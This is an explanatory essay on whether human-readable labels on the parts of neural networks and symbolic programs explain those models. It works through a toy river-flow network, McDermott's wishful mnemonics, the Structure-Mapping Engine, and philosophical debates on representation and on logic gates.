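# Do human-readable labels explain data-driven models?

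## What it means to label a data-driven model

A data-driven model is a model whose parameters come from fitting examples instead of from a theory of the process it predicts. Many systems that forecast rivers, grade medical scans or produce text are data-driven. The best-known type is the artificial neural network, a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. An engineer chooses the layout and the examples, and a fitting procedure sets the numbers. Nobody specifies what the internal parts stand for, so people label them afterwards. A label is a word, phrase or sentence that states what a part of the model stands for or does, such as "responds to fur" or "tracks the season". Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether labels explain how a model works or only impose an interpretation on it.

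The disagreement matters most to people who cannot inspect a model and have to act on someone else's description of it. A doctor who hears that a scan-reading model attends to the lung, and not to a mark that one hospital prints on its films, will trust it in another hospital, and that trust is misplaced if the description is wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) warns that a lack of good explanations in medical image analysis may lead to disastrous results, and notes that researchers rarely test or criticise the explanations they have. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, says that wrong explanations can also put the blame for a mistake on people who had no part in it, and that it is unclear when an explanation counts as incorrect. Schuster and Boge (2025) say that a trustworthy explanation should at least reflect the processes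 that the predictions actually rest on. A label that meets this condition is faithful, meaning that what it says about a part's role in producing the output is true.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is an invented example, not a realistic hydrological model. It forecasts a river's flow from the day's rain r, in millimetres, and the temperature t, in degrees Celsius.

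h1 = max(0, r − 4t)

h2 = max(0, 4t)

flow = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2

The components h1 and h2 are units, also known as neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The weights of h1 are 1 for rain and −4 for temperature. A unit's output for a particular input is its activation.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning, the standard form of training, as constructing a function from a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs. For the river, the dataset would be a table of rain, temperature and measured flow on past days. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the gap between forecast and measured flow as small as it can, and days held back from training show whether the result works on new data. The table contains no correct values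 for h1 or h2 to compare, so no step of the training gives either unit a meaning.

| Rain | Temperature | h1 | h2 | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 1, with h1 overwritten by 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

"Rain", "temperature" and "flow" are input and output labels, and whoever filled in the table knows what they refer to. A name for h1 would be an internal label, which someone has to invent. Suppose an analyst runs the model on several days with 10 mm of rain, varies the temperature, and records h1. The value is 6 at 1 degree, 2 at 2 degrees, and 0 at 2.5 degrees and above, so the analyst labels h1 "cold-weather unit".

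As a description of the activations this is accurate. A reader of the label will naturally conclude that the forecast takes account of the cold, and on the two days in question it does not, since the flow is 5 on both. While both units are active, which means that t is above zero and 4t is below r, the temperature cancels:

flow = 0.5(r − 4t) + 0.5(4t) = 0.5r

Below freezing, which is outside that range, a colder day does bring a higher forecast. At one degree below freezing, h1 is 14, h2 is zero and the flow is 7. An analyst who ran all the tests on frosty days would have found nothing wrong with the label. The value of h1 also depends on more than temperature. On the third line of the table it is 12, twice its value on the first day, which was colder but drier, so "wet-weather unit" would fit those two days better.

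A label can be post-hoc or built-in, and either kind can turn out to be false. "Cold-weather unit" is post-hoc because someone attached it to the finished model after studying it. With a built-in label, the designer decides before training that h1 will stand for, say, snow on the ground, and adds snow measurements to the training to push the unit towards them.

The analyst's evidence was a correlation between h1 and the inputs. In an intervention, the analyst changes an internal value on purpose and observes the output. The last line of the table shows one. On the day with one degree, the analyst overwrites h1 with 2, the value it would have at two degrees, and leaves h2 alone. The flow drops from 5 to 3. This shows that h1 contributes to the flow, which the correlation could not establish. It does not show that the forecast depends on the cold, because a real change of temperature also changes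 h2, and when the analyst overwrites h2 with 8 as well, the flow returns to 5.

Scientists use both sorts of evidence. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) describe a study in which Iten and colleagues plotted a network's activations against known physical quantities. They take the plots to show both that the network had acquired the quantities and how it encoded them. A plot of h1 against temperature, at constant rain, would give a perfectly straight line down to zero, but it would not show whether the output used this information about temperature. In particle physics, Chang and colleagues instead statistically removed physical information from the data, and their network's performance collapsed. That is good evidence that the network relied on the information, but it does not show where in the network the information is, so it cannot support a label on any particular unit.

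### Label as explanation, label as interpretation

One view is that a label is part of the explanation. If someone asks why the forecast was 5, a list of six weights gives them a calculation. The answer "the two units between them pass on the rain, and the temperature cancels" seems to explain why, because it assigns roles to parts. Räz counts methods that align a model's inner parts with human concepts among explanations given after training. *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) argues that a network cannot yield a scientifically valid explanation by itself, because its function comes from data with no falsifiable theory behind it. The paper therefore sets out to map the network's internal representations to concepts that people understand. The weakness of the view is that "cold-weather unit" assigns a role just as fluently as the better answer does,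 so the wording alone cannot show which answer is better.

A second view is that a label is an interpretation laid over an explanation that is complete without it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the most developed version. They hold that neural networks are already explainable, by the same accounts that philosophers of science apply to everything else, and they go through four of these:

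- In a deductive-nomological explanation, the fact follows logically from at least one law together with particular conditions.
- An inductive-statistical explanation infers the fact, with some probability, from a statistical law.
- A causal-mechanical explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to the fact.
- A new-mechanist explanation identifies the entities and activities that regularly bring the phenomenon about.

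Erasmus and colleagues use a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms as their running example. Its developers drew on 58,894 images from 39,272 women, and in testing it agreed with expert assessment 77% of the time across four density categories. To explain why the network put an image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues would list all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. For the river network, the same method derives a flow of 5 from the six weights, r = 10, and t = 1, without using the word "cold".

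Erasmus and colleagues grant that nobody could follow such a list for a real network. They reply that complexity can prevent people from understanding an explanation, which depends partly on the person, but doesn't stop it from being an explanation, because a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. They treat interpretation as a separate step that turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They imagine an explanation that mentions a variable *v* throughout. Further study of the system's set-up shows that *v* means radiologically white tissue, and someone replaces *v* with those words everywhere. They call this a total interpretation because every part of the explanation changes. Their view resembles an older argument that renaming a program's symbols doesn't change how it runs.

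Their account still limits which words one can choose. The product of interpretation is itself an explanation, and what makes something an explanation is that it maps accurately onto the world. A false label therefore yields a false second explanation, even if the first was sound. They also require some justification for substituting one term for another, but they don't offer a procedure for finding out whether a substitution is justified, which is most of the difficulty with internal labels.

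### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the states and causes that produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. If "explanation" means a text that someone can write down, the thesis is false, because the sentences of a scientific explanation have to be true and, he argues, nobody can establish that they are true for an opaque network.

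He gives four arguments against treating the list of weights as an explanation. First, even a full list does not connect the weights intelligibly to features of the input, because in a non-linear network the effect of one input depends on the others. (In the river network, for example, with 10 mm of rain, warming from one degree to two does not change the flow, but warming from three to four adds 2 to it.) Second, many settings of the weights predict equally well, so no one can verify which one generated an output. Third, Carl Hempel, the philosopher who devised the deductive-nomological account, required explanations to include general laws, and a description of one trained model contains only particular facts. Fourth, talk of signals passing between neurons is an analogy, since the network is mathematics and the real causes are in the hardware.

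The argument about verification seems overstated, since anyone who holds the file of weights can read them and rerun the calculation. The multiplicity of solutions does show that a model's behaviour does not determine its internals. For example, a network with a single unit g = max(0, r) and flow = 0.5·g gives the same forecasts as the original wherever h1 and h2 are both active, but it has no part that anyone would call a cold-weather unit. Labels inferred from behaviour alone are therefore unreliable, and when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can observe only its models' behaviour. Páez likens trained models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, which is hard to reconcile with his statement a few pages later that "There is nothing general in a trained ML model".

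His strongest point is about making sense of the weights, but Erasmus and colleagues concede its substance. They call this understanding rather than explanation, as he does, so much of the disagreement is about which word to use. In slides for *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig criticize the weight-listing account more harshly, calling it "very sketchy" and out of line with the methods researchers actually use.

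Páez would aim for understanding instead of explanation. A person demonstrates understanding, measurably, by predicting the system's output on new cases, working out what would have happened otherwise, and repairing the system. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped participants identify the decisive factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. The standard is too loose for internal labels, though, because Páez accepts simplified stand-ins for a model that are "true enough". "Flow is half the rain" would serve a user very well on most days, but neither unit computes it, so it does not help someone who needs to know what h1 does.

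### Labels as hypotheses

The remaining view is that a label is a hypothesis, which explains a model only if it passes tests it could have failed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that some property of a single neuron matters to what the network does. Pictures make this worse, because researchers can read into them what they already believe. Their best example is saliency maps, which are images meant to highlight the parts of an input most relevant to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned.

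Boge and Mosig illustrate the general point with a case from medicine. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons against scurvy in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy occasionally failed and nobody knew why. "Juice from citrus fruit cures scurvy" fitted the early successes, but so did the rival hypothesis that the cure was some compound plentiful only in fresh lemons. The failures of boiled juice and West Indian limes distinguished the two hypotheses, because both remedies were citrus. Without such tests, explanations of data-driven models risk being what Boge and Mosig call "just so stories".

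They borrow a measure from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach to make this exact. Given background evidence B, the power of a hypothesis H to explain new evidence E is

[P(H | E, B) − P(H | not-E, B)] / [P(H | E, B) + P(H | not-E, B)]

where P is a rational observer's degree of belief. The result runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, where it perfectly explains E. A useful test is one where two rivals both explain B but only one of them explains E.

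In the river network, for example, one hypothesis is that h1 raises the forecast in cold weather. A rival hypothesis is that the two units jointly pass on the rain. Both fit the old evidence that h1 falls from 6 to 2 as the day warms. The new evidence is that the flow stays at 5. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds and considers a steady flow 95% likely under the rain hypothesis and 5% likely under the cold one. The rain hypothesis then scores 0.9 and the cold hypothesis −0.9, and the analyst's belief in the rain hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

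The method used to produce a label needs scrutiny too. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) asks researchers to consider how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, and suggests trying methods on systems whose design is already known. The analyst's first method, watching h1 on days of equal rain, does badly at revealing absence because it would have produced the label "cold-weather unit" whether or not the forecast used the temperature.

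This view sets a high standard. A test can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of, and a label that passes on frosty days may fail in spring. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that a claim fit for debugging a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria of success, and that many current interpretations of network internals do not meet these requirements. Untested labels can still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep their intuitions as a source of hypotheses.

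### Four questions for any label

People who hold the three views would judge the same label differently, but they would need the same facts to argue about it. The answers to four questions provide those facts.

1. What does the label apply to? It may be an input, an output, a unit, a direction in the space of activations or a whole internal state. "Cold-weather unit" applies to h1, though a reader may easily take it as a statement about the forecast.

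2. What is the evidence? For h1 it was a correlation, gathered at a single level of rain. The later interventions showed that h1 affects the flow, which is a different claim.

3. What changes if someone swaps the label for another? Calling h1 the "wet-weather unit" alters no forecast, only what people expect of the network. Input labels are different in this respect. A user who mixes up "rain" and "temperature" on the first day enters 1 mm and ten degrees, and gets a flow of 20 instead of 5.

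4. What would one observe if the label were false? If "cold-weather unit" means that h1 falls as the day warms, with rain constant, then a single rise would refute it. If it means that h1 makes the forecast depend on the cold, then a steady flow counts against it, and between zero and two and a half degrees, with 10 mm of rain, the flow is steady. Where nobody can name any such observation, the label is a gloss, an addition for the reader's benefit that forms no part of the explanation.

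## Renaming the symbols inside a program

Researchers argued about empty labels long before today's neural networks existed. In the 1970s, much work in artificial intelligence consisted of writing facts and rules by hand, often in Lisp, a programming language in which a symbol is a string of characters that the programmer picks. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues picked symbols describing what they hoped a program would do. He called these symbols wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in a review with the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed. Those programs did not learn from examples, so they were not data-driven models, but his argument about names also applies to a trained unit.

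### McDermott's test

McDermott says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He says the researcher should instead name the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

He makes the same complaint about semantic networks, which are diagrams of named nodes joined by named links. A programmer who wants to record that happiness is a state of mind draws a node HAPPINESS, a node STATE-OF-MIND, and a link IS-A between them. There is nothing inside either node. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes the test that McDermott proposed: the programmer should put gensyms in the important places and "see if he still admires his system". A gensym is a symbol that Lisp generates automatically and that means nothing in English. With G1073 in place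 of STATE-OF-MIND, the program contains

IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

and McDermott remarks that this looks much more dubious. The essay goes further and renames everything. A reader who meets G1071(G1072, G1073) has no way to tell whether the programmer was thinking of happiness or of hamburgers. The link is as suspect as the nodes, and McDermott spent three pages on careless uses of "is a", by Paine's count.

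### What renaming proves

A slightly larger network makes the argument easier to state. Suppose a program holds two facts and one rule:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

IS-A(STATE-OF-MIND, CONDITION)

If IS-A(x, y) and IS-A(y, z), then IS-A(x, z).

A user who asks whether happiness is a condition gets the answer "yes". Now replace IS-A with G1, and the three nouns with G2, G3 and G4. The facts become G1(G2, G3) and G1(G3, G4), the rule yields G1(G2, G4), and the answer to the corresponding question is still "yes". In general:

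1. The structure of a program and its input together determine its output.
2. The spelling of an internal symbol belongs to neither. All that matters to the program is whether two symbols are the same.
3. So replacing every symbol with a fresh one leaves the computation unchanged.

The replacement has to be consistent. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G3 in one fact and G5 in the other, the program can no longer link the two facts to answer "yes". If two different symbols both become G3, the program may derive things it could not before. A program that prints its own symbols will print different words in the same places.

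None of these steps mentions explanation. To conclude that names explain nothing, one needs a further premise: that if changing something leaves the output unchanged, then that thing cannot help to explain the output. This premise looks false. Consider three lines of code that run once for each number x in a list, with a and b starting at zero:

a = a + x

b = b + 1

c = a / b

Calling c "average" or "maximum" does not change the output, so the name is not one of the output's causes. But only "average" correctly describes c, so we cannot use renaming to determine which names are true. The word "average" can still help to explain the code, because it correctly describes what the three lines do together. Someone who knows that c is the average can work it out for a new list without following the code.

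McDermott's conclusion was more modest than the one people sometimes draw from him. He wrote "until proven innocent", so a researcher who shows that G0034 does some of what understanding involves may restore the old name. The test removes the impression that the English word makes on a reader, and the researcher has to provide evidence instead.

*Truly Part of You* adds that if someone deletes the suggestive names, "they don't grow back". This is true of HAPPINESS, because a bare node gives a reader no clue to its name, but not of c, whose name any programmer could restore from the three lines. G1 is an intermediate case. Its rule shows that the relation carries over from one link to the next, which fits "is a kind of" but also "is north of" and "is an ancestor of". Each further rule or fact would exclude some of these readings, but several may remain possible even for a trained network whose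 weights are all visible.

### How names affect people who read code

Studies of programmers bear on both halves of this argument. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants named the variables in a short program after the original names had been replaced with a, b, c and so on. The researchers wrote the program themselves because existing code was unlikely both to be understandable without comments or variable names and to have an interesting range of variables. They kept very descriptive function names to help the participants. The experiment relies on people being able to work out suitable names from the rest of the code, but it also shows that code has to be written carefully to make this possible.

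Names that programmers chose in good faith can mislead readers. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson, who showed people functions either as the original developers had written them or with the variables renamed to consecutive letters. For three of the functions, the two versions took about equally long to understand. Several participants made mistakes on these functions, all while reading the version with the original names. The researchers concluded that these names were worse than meaningless. The result covers only three functions and several people, so it is weak grounds for giving up on names, but it does show that McDermott's worry extends beyond grand words like UNDERSTAND to names that presumably weren't chosen to impress anyone.

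Phil Agre, who wrote in 1997 about his attempts to reform AI research, thought that grand words persisted because being able to use them was close to the goal of the work. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, he says that AI in practice aims at systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as planning or choosing. He thought that vague words made a method seem widely applicable even where a particular use of it required unreasonable assumptions, though he did not regard this as conscious deception. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. Mitchell extends the term to words about the behaviour and evaluation of AI programs. A wishful mnemonic in her sense may appear only in a description of a system, in which case renaming symbols in the code would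 not remove it.

### Renaming and rescaling the river network

Applying McDermott's test to the river network is easy. Write G0034 for h1, the "cold-weather unit", and every forecast stays as it was. The arithmetic also permits a change that goes deeper than a name. Multiply h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

H = 10·h1 = max(0, 10r − 40t)

flow = 0.05·H + 0.5·h2

On the day with 10 mm of rain and a temperature of one degree, h1 was 6 and H is 60. H contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3 to the flow, h2 contributes 2 as before, and the forecast is still 5. The forecast stays the same for every input because max(0, 10x) equals 10·max(0, x). Any other positive factor would also work, but a negative one would not, because a unit of this kind never outputs a negative number.

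Rescaling changes the file of weights, which renaming does not, but the forecasts still stay the same. This matters for labels that refer to the size of an activation. An analyst who compares the two units on that day finds 6 against 4 in the original network and 60 against 4 in the rescaled one, and might call H the dominant unit, although the contributions to the flow are 3 and 2 in both networks. The effect of an intervention also depends on the scale. Overwriting h1 with 2 lowered the forecast from 5 to 3, but overwriting H with 2 lowers it to 2.1, and the analyst has to write 20 to get the original effect. A label such as "falls as the day warms, with rain constant" is true of both versions of the unit, but "strongly active on cold days" means little unless the analyst also explains how the rest of the network uses the number.

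### The Structure-Mapping Engine

A dispute in cognitive science in the 1990s shows which property of a symbol does affect a computation. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that finds analogies. It takes two descriptions, a familiar one (the base) and a new one (the target), and produces a set of correspondences between them and guesses about the target. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) gives its rules. Two statements can match at first if their predicates, the words outside the brackets, are identical. Predicates that are functions, such as pressure and temperature, may differ if pairing them lets a larger structure match. Each item may have only one partner, and if two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too. Among the remaining mappings, SME ranks those that match whole systems of relations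 higher.

Here is a made-up and much simplified example. The base is about liquid in two containers, A and B, and the target is about a hot brick in cold water:

Base: CAUSE(GREATER(pressure(A), pressure(B)), FLOW(A, B))

Target: GREATER(temperature(brick), temperature(water))

SME pairs GREATER with GREATER because the words are identical. It can then pair pressure with temperature, A with the brick, and B with the water. Finally, it copies over the part of the base that the target lacks, which yields the hypothesis that the temperature difference causes a flow from the brick to the water.

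If someone replaces GREATER with G1 in both descriptions, SME finds the same analogy. It also does so if they write LESS in both places, although an English reader would now get the physics backwards. But if G1 replaces GREATER only in the target, the two relations no longer match, the functions have no larger structure to fit into, and SME no longer finds the analogy. Under the basic rule, the match depends on whether the same token occurs in both places. SME can use techniques that rewrite statements to obtain a match, but then something else has to establish that the two are alike. Similarly, the temperature cancels in the river network only because h1 and h2 receive the same t. It would not cancel exactly if they received readings from two different thermometers, but renaming t would make no difference.

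David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticized SME in 1992 because people had prepared its descriptions by hand. They objected that such programs use small representations that "have the relevant information selected and ready for immediate use". In the example, whoever wrote GREATER twice had already seen what the two situations have in common, and seeing it is arguably the harder part of making an analogy. The three held that perceiving a situation cannot be separated from the rest of thinking about it, even in principle. They preferred Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that finds analogies between strings of letters. Copycat builds much of its own description of a string as it runs, and the description depends partly on the other strings in the comparison.

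Forbus and colleagues agreed that much depends on the representation. They said that encoding a red ball as colour(ball) = red rather than red(ball) affects how the comparison proceeds. But they replied that SME's descriptions usually also contain irrelevant and misleading material, that some have been much larger than Copycat's, and that in several projects other programs had produced them. One such project was PHINEAS, a program meant to explain the behaviour of physical systems by analogy with stored cases. When its designers gave it the hot brick but no theory of heat, it used SME to find the parallel with liquid flowing between two pressures. It then created a new process in which temperature replaced pressure.

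PHINEAS named this process PROCESS-1, and Forbus and colleagues tell readers they will call it heat flow "for simplicity". This is close to the procedure McDermott recommended, in which the program uses a meaningless symbol and people add the English afterwards. The English name is much better justified for PROCESS-1 than for HAPPINESS, because PROCESS-1 comes with relations between temperatures that predict what should happen to a brick in water, and those relations could turn out wrong. The justification was still incomplete at that stage, because PHINEAS had yet to work out what corresponded to the liquid and what counted as a path for the flow.

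The reply addresses the complaint that people typed in the answers, but it does less about the dependence on a common vocabulary. A program that writes descriptions for SME also has to use the same token for two things that are alike, and someone or something has to decide when they are. *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* argues that the whole dispute is mistaken because one theory concerns what all analogies have in common once the representations exist, while the other looks "vertically" at analogy, including how the representations arise. How they arise is the more pressing question for anyone judging labels, because SME can run perfectly on tokens whose English names are wrong.

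### Wentworth's extension to logic and probability

Many people regard logical and probabilistic models as easy to interpret and neural networks as opaque. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this impression comes largely from labels. His example is a diagram of the sort that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to reason about causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model looks transparent. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep:

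| Node | Labels for a garden | Labels for a sleeper |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | season | season |
| G2 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| G3 | rain | exercise |
| G4 | wet sidewalk | sleep quality |
| G5 | slipperiness | productivity the next day |

In either case the model breaks the probability of any combination of values into the same factors:

P(G1, G2, G3, G4, G5) = P(G1) · P(G2 | G1) · P(G3 | G1) · P(G4 | G2, G3) · P(G5 | G4)

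where P(G2 | G1) is the probability of a value of G2 given the value of G1. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to water or to sleep.

Wentworth anticipates the objection that such a model isn't meant to connect its nodes to the world. He agrees, but says that interpretability is about making exactly that connection. Researchers who find a neuron that responds only to trees have linked an internal quantity to something outside the network. To do the same for a probabilistic model, they would have to delete the labels and work out again what each node corresponds to. A programmer can label a node "tree", but checking that it tracks trees is no easier than checking an unnamed neuron. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because when a unit has no name, it is at least obvious that nobody yet knows what it stands for.

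Wentworth's argument works better for nodes that nobody measures, whose values the model has to infer, than for his garden example. If somebody records the weather and the state of the sidewalk every day and enters the figures, a measuring procedure connects the node "rain" to rain, and the name is an input label, as in the river network. Fitting also limits what else the model could describe, because probabilities that match a garden in one town will probably not match anyone's sleep. The name of an unmeasured node, such as "tree", is an internal label, and the programmer's intention to represent trees is not evidence that the node represents them.

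Readers of the post objected to its title. One commenter called the post's point true and important, but argued that if a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is obviously correct to call the network less interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the commenter continued, nobody can interpret either model, and the comparison is misleading even if it is literally true. The commenter suggested a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too", and wanted the post to distinguish today's small models from the enormous ones that general intelligence would presumably require.

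Another commenter replied that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. On this view, a model can be much smaller only if someone understands the process well enough to constrain it, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that there is little more to extract. The exchange narrows Wentworth's claim but doesn't refute it. An analyst can compare five unlabelled nodes with every plausible candidate in an afternoon because there are only five, and the task would be just as easy if the nodes were neurons.

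### Is content a gloss or part of the explanation?

Wentworth assumes that a node might "really" represent trees. Philosophers disagree about what that would mean and whether it would explain anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that takes part in the computation, such as a unit or a direction in the space of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents outside the model, such as a curve in an image. The paper warns that researchers use the word "feature" for both, and so confuse what a model represents with which part does the representing. McDermott's test removes the words for the content but leaves every vehicle in place. Frances Egan and Nicholas Shea disagree about whether this removes part of the explanation.

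Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks it has not. On her account, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, how the system computes it, and the surroundings in which computing it is useful. Statements about what the internal states represent are a gloss on this theory. They connect the mathematics to the ability people wanted to understand, in the words they used to ask about it. She often discusses David Marr's theory of vision, in which a filter computes a function of the light intensities across the retina. In our surroundings, sharp changes in intensity tend to coincide with the edges of objects, so we naturally say that the filter detects edges. If they coincided with something else, the filter would still compute the same function, but we would need a different gloss.

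Shea set out the opposing view in a 2018 book. He starts with systems that natural selection or learning has shaped to reliably bring about certain outcomes. Their internal states are related to the world in ways a system can exploit, for example through correlation. The content of a state is the condition whose relation to that state explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Correct representation then explains the system's successes, and misrepresentation explains its failures. The arithmetic alone would explain how the output follows from the input, but not why the output so often suits the world.

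Egan has an answer to this, because her theory already includes facts about the surroundings. It can explain why the system gets around so well by saying that the filter computes a certain function whose values usually correlate with edges. Shea would say that describing the filter as *representing* edges adds something to this explanation, because it identifies which of the many correlations the system's success depends on. Egan could accept that some correlations matter more than others and still deny that the word "represents" explains anything further. Both positions seem to need the same facts about a system, namely what its parts compute, what they correlate with and which correlations make it succeed. The remaining disagreement is about how to classify the statement that the filter represents edges, which those facts support.

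For Egan, the formula max(0, r − 4t) and the facts about the weather explain what h1 does, and the label "cold-weather unit" is an optional addition. Some additions are still better than others. "Cold-weather unit" misleads readers about the forecast, so an analyst who follows Egan would reject it and look for a more helpful label, without assuming that a correct one exists.

Shea's account can be applied here because the network is trained against the measured flow and can therefore succeed or fail at predicting it. Suppose the river carries about half the rainfall in all weathers. The forecasts are right on mild days because h1 and h2 together vary with the rain. h1's correlation with the cold contributes nothing to that success, so "cold" is not its content. At one degree below freezing, with 10 mm of rain, the forecast is 7 and the river carries 5, so h1's response to the cold explains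 an error. Shea's account therefore rules out "cold-weather unit" as a statement of h1's content even on frosty days, when the label describes the unit's behaviour well. The account may not assign h1 any everyday content at all, since English has no word for r − 4t.

The views differ most clearly when two labels fit everything anyone has observed. Williams and colleagues ask what makes something represent cats and not merely cat-shaped things. If every cat-shaped thing in the training images was a cat, a unit that responds to all of them fits either label. Egan would choose the label according to the analyst's purpose, so a shelter counting its animals and an engineer worried about toy cats could reasonably use different words for the same unit. Shea would ask whether being a cat or being cat-shaped explains the network's success in training. Training may never have separated the two, in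 which case neither label is better justified.

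## Labels on inputs and outputs: a logic gate and a hospital score

Renaming a symbol inside a program does not change the program's answers, but labels on a device's inputs and outputs work differently, as a logic gate shows. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in voltages and produces another voltage. In *Content computation and externalism*, Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, describes a gate that handles 0 to 10 volts. It puts out more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, and less than 5 otherwise. In the table, "high" means above 5 volts and "low" means below.

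| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Anyone with a voltmeter can check the first three columns. The other two translate the voltages into digits. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. If high means 1 at the inputs but 0 at the output, the gate computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 at the inputs but 1 at the output, it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

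Each of these conventions is legitimate. Suppose a factory press has two buttons that each send a high voltage while a worker holds them down, and the press moves only when the gate's output is high. The press then moves only while both of the worker's hands are on the buttons and out of the way, so an engineer would call the circuit an AND gate. Now suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors that send a low voltage when they detect smoke, and a low output sounds a siren. Either detector can set off the siren, so the engineer would call the same circuit an OR gate.

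The label on a wire inside a device, unlike the labels on its inputs and outputs, does not affect which function the device computes. Suppose two such gates are connected so that x and y enter the first, and a wire w carries its output to the second, where z is the other input. If high means 1 everywhere, the pair computes x AND y AND z, whether the engineer calls the wire w, "permission" or G0034. The pair computes the same function if the engineer reverses the digits on w alone, so that high means 0 there. The first gate then computes NAND, and the second outputs 1 when w is 0 and z is 1, so the two reversals cancel. But if the engineer reverses the digits on x, y, z and the final output, the pair computes x OR y OR z.

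### Does AND or OR belong to the gate?

Philosophers disagree about whether the boundary labels are part of the computation or only part of how we talk about it. On the semantic view, what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. The main argument for this view, which Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* calls the master argument, starts from the fact that some physical systems implement several abstract machines at once, in the same place and even in the same physical properties. The gate in the factory press implements both AND and OR, yet someone explaining the press would mention only AND. Nothing in the circuit favors either function, so on Shagrir's view, what the voltages represent must determine which one the gate computes. A chapter of *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) covers this argument and objections to it, including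 one that Shagrir calls "externalism without content".

Gualtiero Piccinini defends the main alternative, the mechanistic view. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, identifies computational states by their functional properties, which can be described without mentioning what anything represents. He later defined physical computation, in a passage quoted in Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*, as a functional mechanism manipulating a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule. "Medium-independent" means that the rule concerns only differences between states, so water pressure in pipes could follow it as well as voltage in a wire. Michael Rescorla's review of Piccinini's book *Physical Computation* gives one of Piccinini's reasons. People could completely understand the computations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on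 a tape, even if its strings of digits meant nothing.

On the mechanistic view, which Piccinini sets out in *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), a system computes only if it has a mechanism whose function is to compute. He rejects the idea that a system computes whenever a computational description can be mapped onto it, because some such description maps onto almost anything. If labels were enough, even a boulder warming in the sun could compute AND.

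That requirement excludes the boulder, but it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019) quote Piccinini as accepting that nobody can tell which of a mechanism's computations is explanatory "without looking outside the mechanism". Piccinini thinks we need to look only at what the device is wired to. If the gate drives a robot's arm that moves only when both inputs are high, the gate computes AND, and the engineer can establish this without asking what any voltage means.

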